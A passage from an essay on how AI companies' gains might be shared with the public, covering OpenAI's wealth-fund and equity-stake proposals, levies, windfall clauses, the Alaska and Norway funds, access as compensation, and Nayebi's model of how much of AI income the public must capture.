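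Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument is that fortunate people have a responsibility to reduce inequality that comes from luck. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology is an unusually powerful way to reduce such inequality, especially while governments fail to transfer enough money. As with the two islands with different soil, many people would call the result unjust even if nobody had mistreated anyone, and the duty to correct it would fall on everyone who is well off, including AI companies.

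The last argument, about the world economy, comes closest to showing that companies wrong someone. States enforce rules of trade and property that most people can't escape. Some of these rules protect industries in rich countries while leaving those in poorer countries exposed to competition, and others let whoever rules a country sell its natural resources. If the rules are unjust, companies that profit from them share responsibility for putting that right. A miner whose government sold the minerals beneath his village and kept the money could complain that a company that buys AI chips gained from a wrong done to him. But he could make the same complaint about a car maker, and what he is owed depends on how much he lost because of the rules, which may have little to do with the value of AI.

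Together these arguments make it hard to defend a company that lets none of the gains reach the world's poorest people, but they don't establish how much is enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that everyone should receive something significant, by whatever method works.

### Who would pay, when and how much

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). As quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It could invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and companies would decide together how to finance it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".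 A critic in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the document marketing copy. The criticism has some basis, at least for the fund, because the proposal doesn't specify who would pay into it or how much, and so doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

OpenAI made a more definite offer in July, when the Financial Times reported that it had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute the same proportion. None of the three had said whether it would, and Congress would probably have to pass a law, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe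 I should do it’* (2026) still described the stake only as something Altman had discussed.

Each person would get little from the stake. If the government paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, the total would be $2.1 billion, or about $6 for each American. Shared among everyone in the world, it would be 26 cents each. Sanders told the Associated Press that people like Altman might hope to "buy off the public" with a 5 percent stake. If all the companies covered by his own bill gave stakes of 5 percent instead of 50 percent, and his estimate of their value is right, each American would get about $103 a year instead of $1,030.

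Kalash proposes a narrower basis for public stakes. Companies that receive public computing power, defence contracts or help with energy would give something back, such as non-voting shares or warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the government may buy at $100 and the price reaches $150, it gains $50 a share. If the price falls to $50, it doesn't buy. The proposal ties the payment to something the public demonstrably provided, but a company that took no public help would owe nothing.

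A levy would take cash instead of shares. Amodei has written that "universal basic income could be financed through taxes on relevant companies", according to the Associated Press. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's document also recommended corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. A tax on profits raises nothing while a company makes losses, whereas shares have value as soon as investors expect profits. But the public can spend tax revenue without waiting for dividends or selling shares.

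The windfall clause is an older proposal, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made in 2020, when no AI company was earning large profits. A company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose a clause took 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion today. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay $160 billion, about $20 for each person in the world. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would pay nothing. Companies can agree to the clause more easily while such profits are unlikely, because they expect to pay little, but it gives no help to people who lose their jobs before profits reach that level.

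| Proposal | Who pays | When | How much | To whom | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Once the fund earns returns | Undecided | Citizens | The government that runs it |
| 5 percent stake | Existing shareholders | Shares at once, income later | $42.6 billion for OpenAI | The American public | The company before the transfer, Congress afterwards |
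| Levy on AI companies | The companies, and perhaps their customers through prices | Each year the tax applies | Whatever the law sets | Whomever the law names | The legislature |
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign | Only after enormous profits | A share of the excess | Humanity in general | Nobody alone, if a court will enforce it |

A company may also want something in return for its money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Kalash adds that giving up a small equity stake may cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. He would attach conditions to any public stake, including that the company gets no protection from competition or liability law and no automatic rescue if it fails. Without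 such conditions, the public could give up much more than $6 a year is worth.

### How Alaska and Norway pay out

Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund and forbids it to spend the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 2016 the usual formula would have given each resident about $2,050, but the governor vetoed half the money and they received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year like other spending. Since 2018 a law has limited total withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, and the dividend competes for that money with public services such as schools and roads.

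Norway's fund also began with oil, as Nayebi (2026) notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, which compares ways for states to claim unusual profits. The fund pays no dividend to individuals. Its money goes into the state budget, so Norwegians receive it as health care or lower taxes. Norwegian governments follow a guideline that spending from the fund should, over time, match its expected real return, which they now put at 3 percent a year, though parliament can spend more in a bad year and less in a good one.

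These rules would matter a great deal for a fund that held AI shares, because their prices can fall quickly. Suppose a fund is worth $100 billion for four years and drops to $40 billion in the fifth. If it paid out 5 percent of its current value each year, the payout would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion. If it paid out 5 percent of its average value over five years, the payout would fall only to $4.4 billion, though it would keep falling if prices didn't recover. Norway also protects its fund by investing its oil money in shares of thousands of foreign companies. A fund that kept only its original AI shares would rise and fall with the AI industry.

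Neither Alaska nor Norway promises people a payment that politicians can't reduce. An AI company that had handed over its shares could no longer stop the payments, which is better than a voluntary donation. But recipients would still need a legislature to keep approving them.

### Access as payment

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's document treats access to AI as a foundation for taking part in the economy, comparable to literacy or electricity. A company could compensate the public partly with access, by publishing a model's weights or offering a service free or below cost. Kalash suggests cheap computing for universities and AI tools for schools and hospitals.

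Access is worth little to people who can't use it. Published weights, for example, do little for a clinic with no computer that can run them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore want investment in the equipment and connections that people need, and tools designed with people whom markets have served badly. People can also benefit indirectly, as when a health service uses a model to read their scans.

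Some forms of access reduce a company's power more than others. A company can end a free service, so people who come to rely on the service depend on the company more than before. The paperwork company gained power over its customers through cheap access. Published weights are different because no one can take back the copies.

Publishing a model's weights is also dangerous because OpenAI could not withdraw them if the model proved more dangerous than expected. A criminal could use Astra's ability to break into hardened systems, whereas he could do little with a seat belt. Published weights would free people from the company more than any other kind of access, but for its most dangerous models they are also the least safe kind to give.

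A company can still share what such a model produces, as OpenAI did when it reported flaws in Firefox for Mozilla to repair. Sharing these results may be the best compensation the public can get for a dangerous capability. But a company could also call a model dangerous because it would rather sell access than give it away. An independent body that saw the evidence could tell people whether the restriction was justified.

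Cheap access can also reduce the money available for other payments. If competition pushes prices down to cost, customers keep the gains and the companies have little profit to share. Nayebi argues that high profits in concentrated markets make a public payment easier to finance, but adds that this doesn't make concentration good. A heavy user of AI would prefer lower prices, while a farmer who never uses it would gain more from a cheque.

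### How much the public would have to capture

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become for a government to finance yearly payments of $12,000 to each American adult, or 11 percent of national output. In his model, machines can do a fixed 42 percent of tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines more productive but creates no new jobs. Costs such as computing, safety and compliance absorb 60 percent of the income from automation, and the public captures a share of the remainder through taxes, ownership or other claims. He calls this a test of policy rather than a forecast.

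The payment is affordable when

*B = Θ × (1 − c) × R*

where *B* is the payment as a share of output, *Θ* (theta) is the share the public captures, *c* is the share lost to costs, and *R* is income from automated capital as a share of output. With the public capturing 14.5 percent, roughly the effective rate of American federal corporate tax, Nayebi calculates that AI would have to make automated work 5.6 times as productive as it is today. If the public captured 33 percent, the figure would fall to 3.2. Higher capture could thus take the place of a good deal of technical progress.

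He finds that moving on to full nationalisation brings smaller gains. The last row below shows the result of his formula for complete public capture, and the last column gives the income each payment would require.

| Share the public captures | Productivity needed, compared with today | Capital income needed, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 percent | 5.6 times | 190 percent |
| 33 percent | 3.2 times | 83 percent |
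| 100 percent | 1.6 times | 28 percent |

The first row is impossible because income from capital can't be 190 percent of everything a country produces. Even if it were 100 percent, the present public share of 14.5 percent would come to only 5.8 percent of output after costs, about half of what the payment requires. So on Nayebi's assumptions about costs, no amount of progress in AI would finance the payment unless the public captured at least 27.5 percent. This makes his case for higher capture stronger, but the figure of 5.6 shouldn't be used to measure how much progress higher capture replaces.

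The finding about nationalisation also needs care. Capturing all capital income instead of 33 percent lowers the productivity needed by 1.6, compared with 2.4 for the first step, and takes far more of the income, but it still halves the requirement. Nayebi's case against nationalisation rests partly on costs, which a badly run state company could increase. Capital in the model also includes every machine that does automated work, so capturing all its income would mean taking over much more than the AI companies.

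A smaller payment of 5 percent of output would be easier to fund. It would require capital income equal to 86 percent of output at today's rate of capture, or 38 percent if the public captured a third. Neither result determines who should receive the money. Nayebi warns that the country able to tax an AI company may not be the only one with a claim on its profits.

### What a payment can repair

Money can make up for a material loss if enough of it reaches the person who suffered the loss. The displaced claims assessor is $6,800 a year worse off than he would be without AI. Covering his loss through an equal payment to every American would cost $2.3 trillion a year. An equal dividend fits the claim that everyone should share in the gains, but insurance against lost wages would be a far cheaper way to help the people AI has made poorer, because it would pay only those who lost income.

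For authors whose books developers used without permission, a fee can cover what they would have charged but can't give them back the chance to refuse. A right to withhold their work would protect that chance in future training.

Payment is less help to the journalist who is afraid to criticise the paperwork company. If she receives $1,000 a year but the company can still close her account at will, she is richer but just as dependent on it. She would be more dependent if the company could also stop the payments. A non-voting public stake wouldn't help her, because it is designed to leave decisions with the company.

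A secure income can still reduce some kinds of domination. A worker who could live for a year without wages can refuse a bad employer, so Widerquist's complaint that people without property have to work for those who own it would be much weaker. The income would have to be large, unconditional and outside the company's control. The $6 from OpenAI's stake is too little to let anyone refuse a job, and even a generous income would not give the journalist another model to use if all the leading companies refused her.

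Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list exposure to risk as another reason developers might owe people payment. For a small danger of a limited harm, a payment beforehand and compensation afterwards may be enough. A substantial risk of death is different, for the same reasons that it is so hard to price. An automatic dividend also doesn't show that anyone has agreed to the danger. If a company offered everyone $1,000 to accept the risk of its next model and 99 people in 100 took the money, the one who refused would still be in as much danger as the rest.
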